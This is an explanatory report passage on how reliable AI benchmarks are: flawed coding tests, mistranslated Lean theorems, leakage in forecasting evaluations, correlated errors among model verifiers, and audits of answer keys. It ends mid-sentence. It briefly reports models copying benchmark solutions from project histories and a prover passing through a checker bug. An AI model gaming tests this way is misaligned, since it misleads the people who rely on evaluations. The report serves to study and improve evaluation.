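The reviews differed most on tests that cover too little. Engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. Both figures may be low because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task with lenient tests produces fewer failures. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

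A model can still pass a broken task. The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, so if only about 70% of them are sound, the top-scoring model passed some broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and memorized or copied solutions could explain some of the others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

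OpenAI blames the flawed tasks on their source. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, with the discussion around it in mind, rather than to define every acceptable solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for benchmarks. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI hasn't published its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, outsiders can't recompute scores on the sound tasks or check whether the verdicts are right.

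### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics seems to offer a stricter test than code, because nobody has to choose sample inputs. In Lean, a language for writing formal statements and proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that each proof establishes its statement. But a person or model first has to translate the statement from English, and Lean does not check the translation.

The claim that if *a* − *b* = 0, then *a* = *b* is true in ordinary arithmetic. It becomes false if the translator declares *a* and *b* as Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because subtraction then stops at zero and 2 − 3 = 0. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as well formed, but no model can prove it. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such faults in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings,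 many of them false alarms or repeats across versions, and proved 398 faults. The researchers corrected by hand 20 of the statements proved faulty. Two AI provers had solved none of the 20 originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two.

A translation can also make a problem too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI system for mathematics, solved a formal version of a Paul Erdős problem that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof. The kernel accepted the proof because it was valid for the weaker version.

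*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often this mismatch occurs. An agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks, using searches and Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the English. Human reviewers examined the 67 translations that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 24% of all the statements had a translation that passed Lean's check but changed the meaning. Lean's error messages considerably raised the number of well-formed translations, but an agent can remove an error by changing what the statement says, and the judges rejected nearly half of the additional translations.

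Newer models do much better. With a single attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted by GPT-5.2, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2's own. A review of their 54 rejected translations found only 4 real errors, and most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that did the review, so it was partly marking its own work. Lean proofs support the finding by showing that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent.

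Research mathematics is harder to translate, even for specialists. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing Lean versions of 50 recent theorems and reviewed each one closely. AI models then audited these versions and found mistakes in 11. For seven other theorems, the audit found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem sets an upper limit on a positive quantity, using the logarithm of a set's size. If the size is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the limit is impossible to meet. Experts would assume a size of at least 2, but in Lean that assumption has to be written out. Formal Conjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 statements, had received 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

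The provers can also exploit bugs in the software around the kernel. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug, since fixed, that let a proof appear to succeed without the usual check.

### Questions about events that haven't happened

Later events settle the answers to forecasting questions. The model gives a probability, and the question "resolves" when someone records the outcome. A common measure is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

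*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects questions about future events every night. People wrote some of them for prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the rest by filling in templates from regularly updated data, for example asking whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. These generated questions call for forecasts at eight intervals, from 7 days to 10 years. Every two weeks, the organisers release 1,000 questions, and developers have 24 hours to submit their models' answers.

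In ForecastBench, a program can resolve the data questions by looking up the new value. Market questions may stay open for months, and until they close, the benchmark scores each forecast against the previous day's crowd forecast. These provisional scores measure agreement with the crowd, so a model that correctly disagrees scores badly at first.

Question templates also become familiar. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that developers now know the types of data question and where the answers come from, so they can prepare for them. The superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) who supplied the human baseline in 2024 could not prepare in this way.

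To get more varied questions, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had models write questions from 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts. An agent reads one of these texts, searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions. Without the search, models wrote questions about things that could no longer happen, such as a space mission that had already been postponed. A second agent adds a deadline and exact criteria. Other agents then rate whether each question is worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve, and only questions with the top rating on all three are kept. These checks and the removal of duplicates left 1,499 of 14,073 questions. One was whether the number of US measles cases in 2025 would reach 2,000.

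The system wrote the questions in autumn 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 questions on which they disagreed.

### Ambiguous questions and wrong outcomes

To check the results, an expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand. Two of the system's yes-or-no answers were wrong. Three questions should have been annulled (withdrawn because nobody could settle them properly), but the system identified only one of them. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment (plausible range 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the system resolves 4.9% incorrectly (1.6% to 9.8%).

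They compare the first figure with about 8% for Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. That falls just inside their range, so the advantage is uncertain. Other forecasters read 149 of the questions and rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 25 as trivial or uninteresting.

It is hard to confirm that an event didn't happen. If the US had attacked Greenland, newspapers would have reported it, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it didn't. The same reasoning failed for a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Searches found no reports that it had, and the Gemini agents got the answer wrong. Answering the question required checking the list itself, and agents often struggle with databases that have search forms.

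Recording an outcome incorrectly worsens the scores of the best forecasts most. If a model gives a probability of 0.95 to an event that happens, its Brier score is 0.0025, where lower is better. If the system wrongly records that the event didn't happen, the score becomes 0.9025, while a model that answered 0.5 gets 0.25 either way.

### Predicting the past

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often test models by asking them to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show several ways the answer can leak.

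When a forecasting test includes only questions whose answers are already known, that selection can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and a researcher used the question in a test in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025, and the answer has to be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason.

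Questions written from old news have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such set of yes-or-no questions, even simple classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses a prompt for questions with short answers, such as a name, which removes the advantage of guessing "yes", but the source article still determines which events the questions cover.

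Date-limited searches can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to the months before October 2024 and found a page that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that month. Even pages that do predate the cutoff can give clues, because today's search rankings can reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before the pandemic gave prominence to the city's virology institute.

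The tested model's training data may also include the outcome, and its stated training cutoff isn't reliable. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only events after the model's release, or at least a few months after the stated cutoff. They would also keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

FutureSearch, where Bosse and colleagues work, has released 1,417 questions written before the outcomes were known, together with web pages saved at the time. This keeps hindsight out of both the questions and the search results, but a model trained later may still know what happened. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about tests that hide dates from the model. Such memory is hard to detect when there are few events. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which studies models that read central-bank statements,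 finds that a year has too few varied outcomes to reveal whether a model remembers particular quarters.

Leakage could easily explain a small lead. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The system was ahead only after a statistical adjustment that the crowd's forecasts didn't receive, and an informal test on other questions didn't reproduce the result. Wrongly dated search results may also have helped the system by revealing later information.

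### Cost, delay and luck

Both methods shift the work from writing answers to other tasks. Running code is easy, but the auditing is laborious, and OpenAI's engineers alone made 1,430 separate reviews for SWE-Bench Pro. With forecasts, the work is in finding out what happened. The expert who checked Bosse and colleagues' questions spent 13 minutes on each, even with AI assistance, so resolving all 1,499 by hand would take about 325 hours.

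Tests on code usually finish within minutes, while the quickest ForecastBench questions take a week to resolve and the slowest will resolve only after every current model has gone out of use. The delay ensures that no model can have seen the answer. Tasks taken from repository history lack this protection because their solutions were public before the benchmark existed.

A correctly recorded outcome is also weaker evidence about a forecaster than a correct test result is about a patch. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and one model always forecasts 0.7 and another 0.6. The first model is better, but the second gets the better Brier score whenever the event doesn't happen, on 30% of the questions. The first model's average score, where lower is better, is lower by 0.01, and the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The expected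 gap reaches twice its standard error after about 340 independent questions. Questions about the same war or election aren't independent, so a real benchmark needs more.

Mistakes in tests are easier to repair than mistakes in forecasting questions. If a test is too strict, its builders can correct it and rerun every patch they have kept, as Yu and colleagues did with their stronger tests. Organisers can't repair an ambiguous forecasting question by rewording it, because the models gave their probabilities for the original wording. They can only annul the question and wait for the next set.

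## Checking generated items with other models

Many generated items cannot be checked by running a program or waiting for a later event, and having people read every item is slow. Builders often have a model check each item before it enters the benchmark. The table lists five such checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Input | Comparison | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The finished item, returned to the generator | The generator's second opinion with its first | Anything the generator still believes |
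| Round trip | The source and the question | A new answer with the answer key | Misreadings that both answers share |
| Majority vote | The question, asked many times or of several models | The most common answer with the key | Popular mistakes |
| Verifier from another family | The whole item, sometimes with the source | The verifier's verdict with the generator's key | Mistakes common to both families |
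| Fresh call without the proposed answer | The question and the selected evidence | A new answer with the fact the question was built on | Errors in the evidence or in its selection |

This order assumes the checks are otherwise alike. A vote among models that can't see the source can easily be weaker than a single answer from a model that can see it.

### Asking the generator to look again

In self-review, the model that wrote an item checks whether its answer key is right. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* while building BenchMaker, a system that writes multiple-choice items. Self-review helped slightly in mathematics and very little on questions like those in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

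Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model gets 60% of questions right, and 75% of the answers that pass the check are right, the gain is 15 points. Models gained least from checking their own answers, and the more accurate models were more likely to accept their own mistakes. One possible reason is that newer models already check their work while solving, leaving fewer errors for a separate check to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

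### Answering again from the source

A round trip hides the key and has a model answer the question from the source. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, give an example based on a passage about Boston's baseball team:

1. One model picks a possible answer from the passage, "1903".
2. Another writes a question for it, "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
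3. A third reads the passage and the question, and answers "1903".
4. A program keeps the item because the two answers match.

A round trip can catch errors that quotation matching can't, such as the wrong key "1756" in the item about Fort William Henry. A model answering from the same passage would probably give 1757, and the mismatch would reveal the error, but the item would pass if the model also gave 1756.

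When Alberti and colleagues inspected a sample by hand, 39% of the 46 items that passed the filter were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that failed. The filter helped, but most of the items that passed were still wrong. The researchers wanted training data, and the filtered items did improve the models they trained, but a benchmark with that many errors would be useless. All three models were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. Current models misread passages far less often, but they can still make the same misreading twice, which a round trip can't detect.

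### Taking a vote

A builder can also ask a model the same question many times and compare its most common answer with the answer key. This removes random slips, but not errors the model makes consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question, using four-option, graduate-level science questions. In 77% of sets, GPT-4.1 gave one answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the figure was 36%. Some of the agreement came from a bias toward options in certain positions.

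Newer models get many more of these questions right, but a confident majority answer is still least reliable on the hard questions that benchmark builders look for.

### Choosing a verifier from another family

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, checking brought larger gains when the verifier and solver came from different model families (groups of related models, each usually from one company) than when they came from the same one. The more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. This supports designs like FLAME's, in which Claude checks Gemini's solutions, though using different families doesn't make the two models' mistakes independent.

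### Hiding the proposed answer

A verifier that sees a plausible answer may accept it. *MuLA-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its 5,038 questions about long audio recordings. GPT-5.6 Sol extracts facts from a recording's subtitles, selects some as evidence and writes a question without an answer. A second call, without access to the first conversation, receives the question and evidence and works out the answer. This resembles a round trip, except that the second call supplies the answer key instead of testing an existing one. Both calls use the same model, so a habitual misreading can still affect both.

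They apply the same idea to sounds. A specialised model proposes events such as laughter or applause. Without seeing these proposals, Gemini 3.1 Pro lists the sounds it detects in the clip. It then compares its list with the proposals and keeps, changes or deletes each one. Human experts still rejected 56 sound events.

The fresh call can't detect evidence that the selection left out. If a question asks for every ingredient in a recipe and the selected facts omit one, the answer will omit it too. A later check compares the item with the transcript, but for long recordings it covers only parts from the beginning, middle and end. For questions that asked for a complete list, Yang and colleagues therefore had experts search the whole transcript.

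### BenchMaker: no source at all

BenchMaker has no source documents to check its items against. A user describes the ability to test, and a generator model (GPT-4o mini by default) uses what it learned in training to write the question, a worked solution (the rationale), the options and the answer key.

In stepwise self-correction, the model checks each part immediately after writing it and starts again if it finds a mistake. Once the item is complete, the same model answers the question several times, and a program selects the most common answer. If that answer differs from the key, the model compares the rationales for the two answers and decides which one to keep. Yuan and colleagues chose a comparison because earlier research had found that models judge two answers side by side more accurately than one answer alone. If the most common answer matches the key, the model doesn't compare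 rationales, so a mistake it makes both in writing the item and in answering it goes undetected.

To measure the effect, they had another model, Qwen-Plus, judge whether each item was sound and its answer key was correct. They adjusted for the length of the judge's analysis, because long analyses had led it to mark down good items. They then scaled the results so that MATH, a human-written set of competition problems, scored 1.

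| BenchMaker on MATH-style items | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Generator with a simple prompt | 0.665 |
| With steps to make the items more varied | 0.623 |
| With stepwise self-correction added | 0.924 |
| With repeated answering and comparison added | 1.019 |
| Full system, which also aims for harder questions | 0.930 |

Most of the improvement came from stepwise self-correction, although reviewing finished items had achieved little. Mistakes may be easier to catch before the rest of the item builds on them. The two steps also lowered the tested models' error rate on the hardest items from 62.8% to 51.5%, probably because fewer correct answers were marked wrong due to errors in the answer key.

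A score above 1 means that the judge found fewer faults in the items than in MATH, but the items may not actually have fewer. Yuan and colleagues also checked 80 random items by hand. Three had a wrong key and three had no correct option, so 7.5% were faulty, though with so few items the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%. The judge flagged five of the 80, which implies an error rate of 6.3%, close to the rate found by hand. But it caught only three of the six faulty items, and the other two it flagged were sound. Yuan and colleagues report no hand check of items made without the two steps, so the real reduction in errors is unknown.

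The limits are clearer outside mathematics. BenchMaker's commonsense items scored 1.032, above the human-written HellaSwag benchmark. In one sample item, Mark accepts an award for volunteering at a family reunion. He doesn't mention his sister Lily, who organised the event that helped him win it, and the question is how she is most likely to respond. In all four options she congratulates him and complains that her work went unnoticed, but only option C counts as correct. Nothing in the story makes C more likely than the others, but if the generator consistently picks C, repeated answering will confirm it as the key.

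*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), published at the ACL conference, describes BenchMaker as "comparable" to human-written benchmarks "on most metrics". The 2025 version of the paper described it as superior or comparable on every measure. BenchMaker's items cost half a cent each, and 21 models' scores on them closely tracked the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, so a benchmark with some faulty items can still rank models similarly.

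Other builders report far fewer errors. For *MIRROR* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own abilities, one author audited 420 items that models had written and verified, and found one genuine labelling error. But the author had initially disagreed with the automatic labels on 42 items, and attributed some of those disagreements to ambiguous items, which a stricter audit would count as faulty.

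### Why models agree on wrong answers

Models learn from much of the same text, so they can all pick up the same common misconception. Checking an item against a database avoids this problem because the query result doesn't depend on what the models learned.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed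 a connection.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

share accepted by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims pass both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 2.9% pass both. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the stronger one accepts.

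The study tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows that switching to a more accurate checker can reduce joint acceptance more than switching to one from a different family. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 2.9% to 2.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing the checker that accepts 10% of false claims with one from the same family that accepts 5% reduces it to 2.0%.

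Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from mixing model families, perhaps because their verifiers read another model's solutions. A wrong answer can be more persuasive when its reasoning is familiar to the verifier, and the fixed claims in the other study contained no such reasoning.

Builders can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give a model two opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two verifiers each accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses a shared error when both verifiers reject the true claim and accept the false one, because each verifier's answers are then consistent.

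### Three verifiers, fewer than two votes

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items with wrong answer keys, and three verifiers each miss 100 of them. A majority vote misses an item when at least two verifiers miss it. The table compares the results when the verifiers' errors are independent with one possible pattern in which the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.4.

| Wrong keys out of 1,000 | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
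|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three verifiers | 1 | 28 |
| Missed by exactly two | 27 | 54 |
| Missed by exactly one | 243 | 108 |
| Missed by each verifier | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by the majority vote | 28 | 82 |

The three-verifier vote removes almost three-quarters of the misses if the verifiers' errors are independent, but only reduces them from 100 to 82 if the errors are correlated. Depending on how the errors overlap, the same correlation could produce anywhere from 46 misses to 138, which would be worse than using one verifier. Requiring all three to accept an item would cut the misses to 28, but it would also reject more good items.

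The correlation of 0.4 is realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli calculates the equivalent number of independent votes as *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*], where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation. By this formula, the nine judges count as about 2.2 votes, and three judges with a correlation of 0.4 count as 1.7. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

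Some of these shared errors may be differences of interpretation, since people also disagree about many of the sentences. But the panel was also worth only two independent votes on a separate test, where the models chose the better of two answers.

### Generators do better on their own tests

Shared mistakes matter most when the generator also takes the test. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), who include some of BenchMaker's developers, had seven models write benchmarks and then take them. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group, so that an average model scores 1. On average, a model scored 0.103 higher on its own benchmark than on a human-written one in mathematics, and 0.058 higher in language understanding.

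They then separated three possible causes. To isolate the effect of wrong keys, they kept human-written questions but used the model's own answers as the key. Wrong keys accounted for 67% of the combined effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, and the choice of topics and the writing style accounted for the rest. A model gets credit whenever it repeats a mistake in its own key, so it can benefit without recognising its own work.

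The experiment measured whether models do better on their own tests, but it did not check for bias towards related models. Kim and colleagues found signs of such bias when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Doing so inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially models from the same company.

*Silencer* also tries to remove the bias. Each generator sees the other models' answers and reconsiders its key, and a program then combines the benchmarks, giving less weight to those that seem more biased. In mathematics, the average bias fell from about 0.12 to 0.014, because mixing generators stopped any one model from benefiting much from its own mistakes. But the share of correct keys, as judged by OpenAI's o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

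### When the verifier can see the source

Most of these experiments tested what models know or can work out. A verifier that can read the source has an easier task, because it only has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the key. Lu and colleagues found that checking brings the largest gains in mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where testing a solution takes less work than finding one. The gains are smaller for factual recall, because a model needs the same knowledge to check a fact as to supply it. A source provides that knowledge, which is why the judges in Kumar and colleagues' study improved so much when they saw the retrieved passages.

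Two other studies support this. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), a model compared extracted records with the original articles, and people agreed with its verdict on 96 of 112 records. All 49 sampled records that both the model and a simpler automatic grader had accepted were correct, although with a sample this small the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examines summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their source. When a GPT and a Gemini model agreed with each other but not with the label, human adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on another. When only the GPT model disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with that model 8% and 30% of the time. Agreement between the models was useful evidence, but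 both were still wrong in a substantial minority of cases.

The advantage is greatest when one passage states the answer plainly. It shrinks when the verifier has to search a long document for exceptions, when it has to repeat a long calculation that the source makes possible but doesn't include, or when the meaning of the passage is open to dispute. Kohli's judges could see both sentences and still made many of the same errors.

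A verifier that relies on the source will also tend to accept the source's mistakes. For example, the physics textbook's figure for renewable electricity in Germany is far too low, which a verifier without the book might flag.

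## Expert review and audits of answer keys

Verifiers tend to make the same mistakes as the generator, so builders often have people review items too, before release or in a later audit. Reviewers can look things up and ask colleagues, but their time is expensive and they sometimes disagree. The value of their approval depends on their instructions and on which items they see.

### How people check an item

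In independent solving, a reviewer answers the question without seeing the answer key, then compares their answer with it. Islam and colleagues' experts checked FLAME this way. A plausible key can't influence the reviewer's answer, and an answer that differs from the key may turn out to be a second valid one. But the reviewer has to be able to solve the problem, which rules out most people when the items are hard.

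Reviewers can also check whether the source supports the key, as those of YourBench and IRB mostly did. This takes less expertise but can't catch errors in the source. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of whether models are fooled by misleading context, 149 of 150 sampled items passed a human audit. The annotators assumed that the source facts were correct and checked only whether each text followed the intended design, so an item built on a false claim would have passed.

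Two people can also annotate the same item separately and then discuss any disagreement. A second reader can catch a problem the first one misses. In the MisleadQA audit, one annotator rejected the only failed item on two of the three criteria, while the other accepted it on all three. It is best to record both verdicts before the discussion, because afterwards it is hard to tell whether an annotator who changed their verdict found a mistake or just gave way.

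Finally, a reviewer can mark the page and the words that support the answer. This takes longer, but it forces the reviewer to find the evidence, and anyone who later doubts the key can check it quickly.

### What experts rejected from XL-DocBench

*XL-DocBench* (2026) combines several of these methods. It tests models on annual reports, regulations, clinical guidelines and other professional documents, with a median length of 211 pages. A model wrote questions meant to require several chapters or sections. A judge then reviewed the chosen sections with one left out at a time, and rejected a question if the rest were enough to answer it. Other filters removed questions that were ambiguous, involved meaningless arithmetic, or could be answered by a model without any document.

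After that, 194 experts reviewed the candidate questions with the full documents. They answered each question again, marked the supporting pages and quotations, and flagged ambiguity or missing support. They could fix an answer's format if the evidence was clear. Of 3,550 candidates, 2,104 (59.3%) passed. The builders then dropped 585 of these as too easy, leaving 1,519.

About two in five candidates (41%) failed, compared with one in seven for YourBench. Document length may explain much of the difference, since a generator that reads a rule on page 40 can easily miss an exception on page 190. The 41% is not the share of items with wrong keys, because an item with a correct key could fail for having an ambiguous question, and the builders ran some of their filters again after the expert review.

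The experts also narrowed down the evidence for questions in the final set, from an average of 9.13 pages per question proposed by the automatic steps to 2.30. Those steps only located evidence to within a chapter or section, so the extra pages weren't necessarily wrong, but a shorter list is much more useful to someone who wants to check the answer.

### What to keep from a review

A reviewer's approval is easier to trust if other people can retrace the review. *SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a record that allows this for each of 124 expert-written questions about scientific papers. The record contains the source documents, the question, the reference answer, the location of the evidence and the scoring method. Someone other than the question's author checks that the papers contain the answer, that the reference is correct and that the instructions are clear.

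They also gave each question to four models and removed it if all four answered correctly. If all four failed, someone had to confirm independently that the evidence was sufficient and the reference was stable.

A page number is much less useful once the source changes, as the Divigel label did. To make such changes detectable, a record can include a fingerprint of each source file, a short code computed from the file's contents. The code changes if anyone edits the file, so a later auditor can tell whether the reviewer saw the same version.

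When a program computes the keys, the program is worth reviewing too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) compares the code behind a benchmark on US tax rules with the instructions given to the tested models. The instructions set a minimum of zero for one line of the tax form, but the program omitted it. Adding the minimum changed 27 of the 300 keys. Reviewers checking individual items could have found these errors only one at a time.

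### Letting models choose what people check

Rechecking every item in a large benchmark is impractical, so auditors often use models to choose which items to check. They run several strong models on the benchmark, then have people review the items where the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. If the models were wrong for unrelated reasons, their answers would be spread across the options, so agreement suggests a problem with the item.

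According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong for 63 of them, and the other six remain unresolved. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already identified 34 of the errors, and Yue and Vance used the models' answers to find 29 more.

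One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because GDP measures domestic production. The models' shared answer matched the researchers' judgment in 61 of the 63 cases. In one of the other two, no option was fully correct.

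The method raised few false alarms but missed most known errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in the set that Yue and Vance used, and the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 of those, or 40%. If the models detect the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 wrong keys they found imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. This rough estimate is probably too low, because errors that are hard for experts to notice may be hard for models too.

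The method also works better on MMLU than it would on harder tests. Most MMLU questions are easy for current models, so when the models all contradict a key, the key is usually wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which eight answers all agreed. On three question sets, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, and on a much harder set 79% were. The paper counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the published key, so some of those answers may have been right, but probably not most.

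*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) treats the items it flags only as candidates. On 134 of the 1,500 questions in MMStar, a test of image understanding, all usable answers from three models agreed on an option other than the key. This agreement doesn't prove the key wrong, because when two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% if their answers were unrelated. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes three suspicious science questions that researchers checked by hand. They found independent evidence of a wrong key for only one. Another was ambiguous, and the third repeated a wrong option.

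Flags from ordinary programs also need checking. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) draws on official Taiwanese exams that often reuse questions, and it used a program to look for questions whose official key had changed between years. The program flagged 27 of 31,312 groups of repeated questions, but only two were real conflicts. In 14 of the other groups, the questions came with different pictures, such as heart traces, so the answers should differ. Nine more differed only in spacing or punctuation.

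### Faulty items without a wrong key

*From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of the answer keys for 612 medical test questions. Claude Opus 5.5 did the audit after 12 models had taken the test, without seeing their answers or how many had been right. It chose its own answer to each question before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then examined every question Claude had flagged.

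| Questions | Audited | Flags that stood | Wrong or outdated key | Equally defensible alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models missed | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All 12 models solved (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 107 questions that every model missed, 61% had some fault, but only 19 (18%) had a wrong or outdated key. More often, the question had a second defensible answer or was too unclear to have any. An audit that counted only wrong keys would therefore miss most of the faulty questions in this group.

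A weakness of using a model as the auditor is that it can accept another model's false claims. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a model auditor accepted another model's claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. A human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1867.

### Wrong keys that models share

Like FLAME's extra samples, an audit guided by disagreement can't find a wrong key that the models agree with. *From Small to Large* includes a sample of questions that every model had solved, where such keys would be found, but Claude Opus 5.5 could share the other models' mistakes.

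This is probably a bigger problem for model-written benchmarks than for MMLU. People wrote MMLU's answer keys, so the errors in them and the models' mistakes mostly have different causes. A model-guided audit of a model-written benchmark may find a share of errors well below the 40% in Yue and Vance's comparison.

The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the undisputed items too. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the models dispute the keys of 100. Experts check all 100 and find 50 wrong keys, then check a random 60 of the other 900 and find none. That result is still compatible with an error rate as high as 4.9% among the 900, or 44 wrong keys. The benchmark's key error rate could therefore be between 5.0% and 9.4%, and at the upper end, almost half of the wrong keys would be ones that no model disputed.

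### What a clean sample shows

The 4.9% comes from a short calculation. If a share *p* of all keys is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items include no wrong key is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

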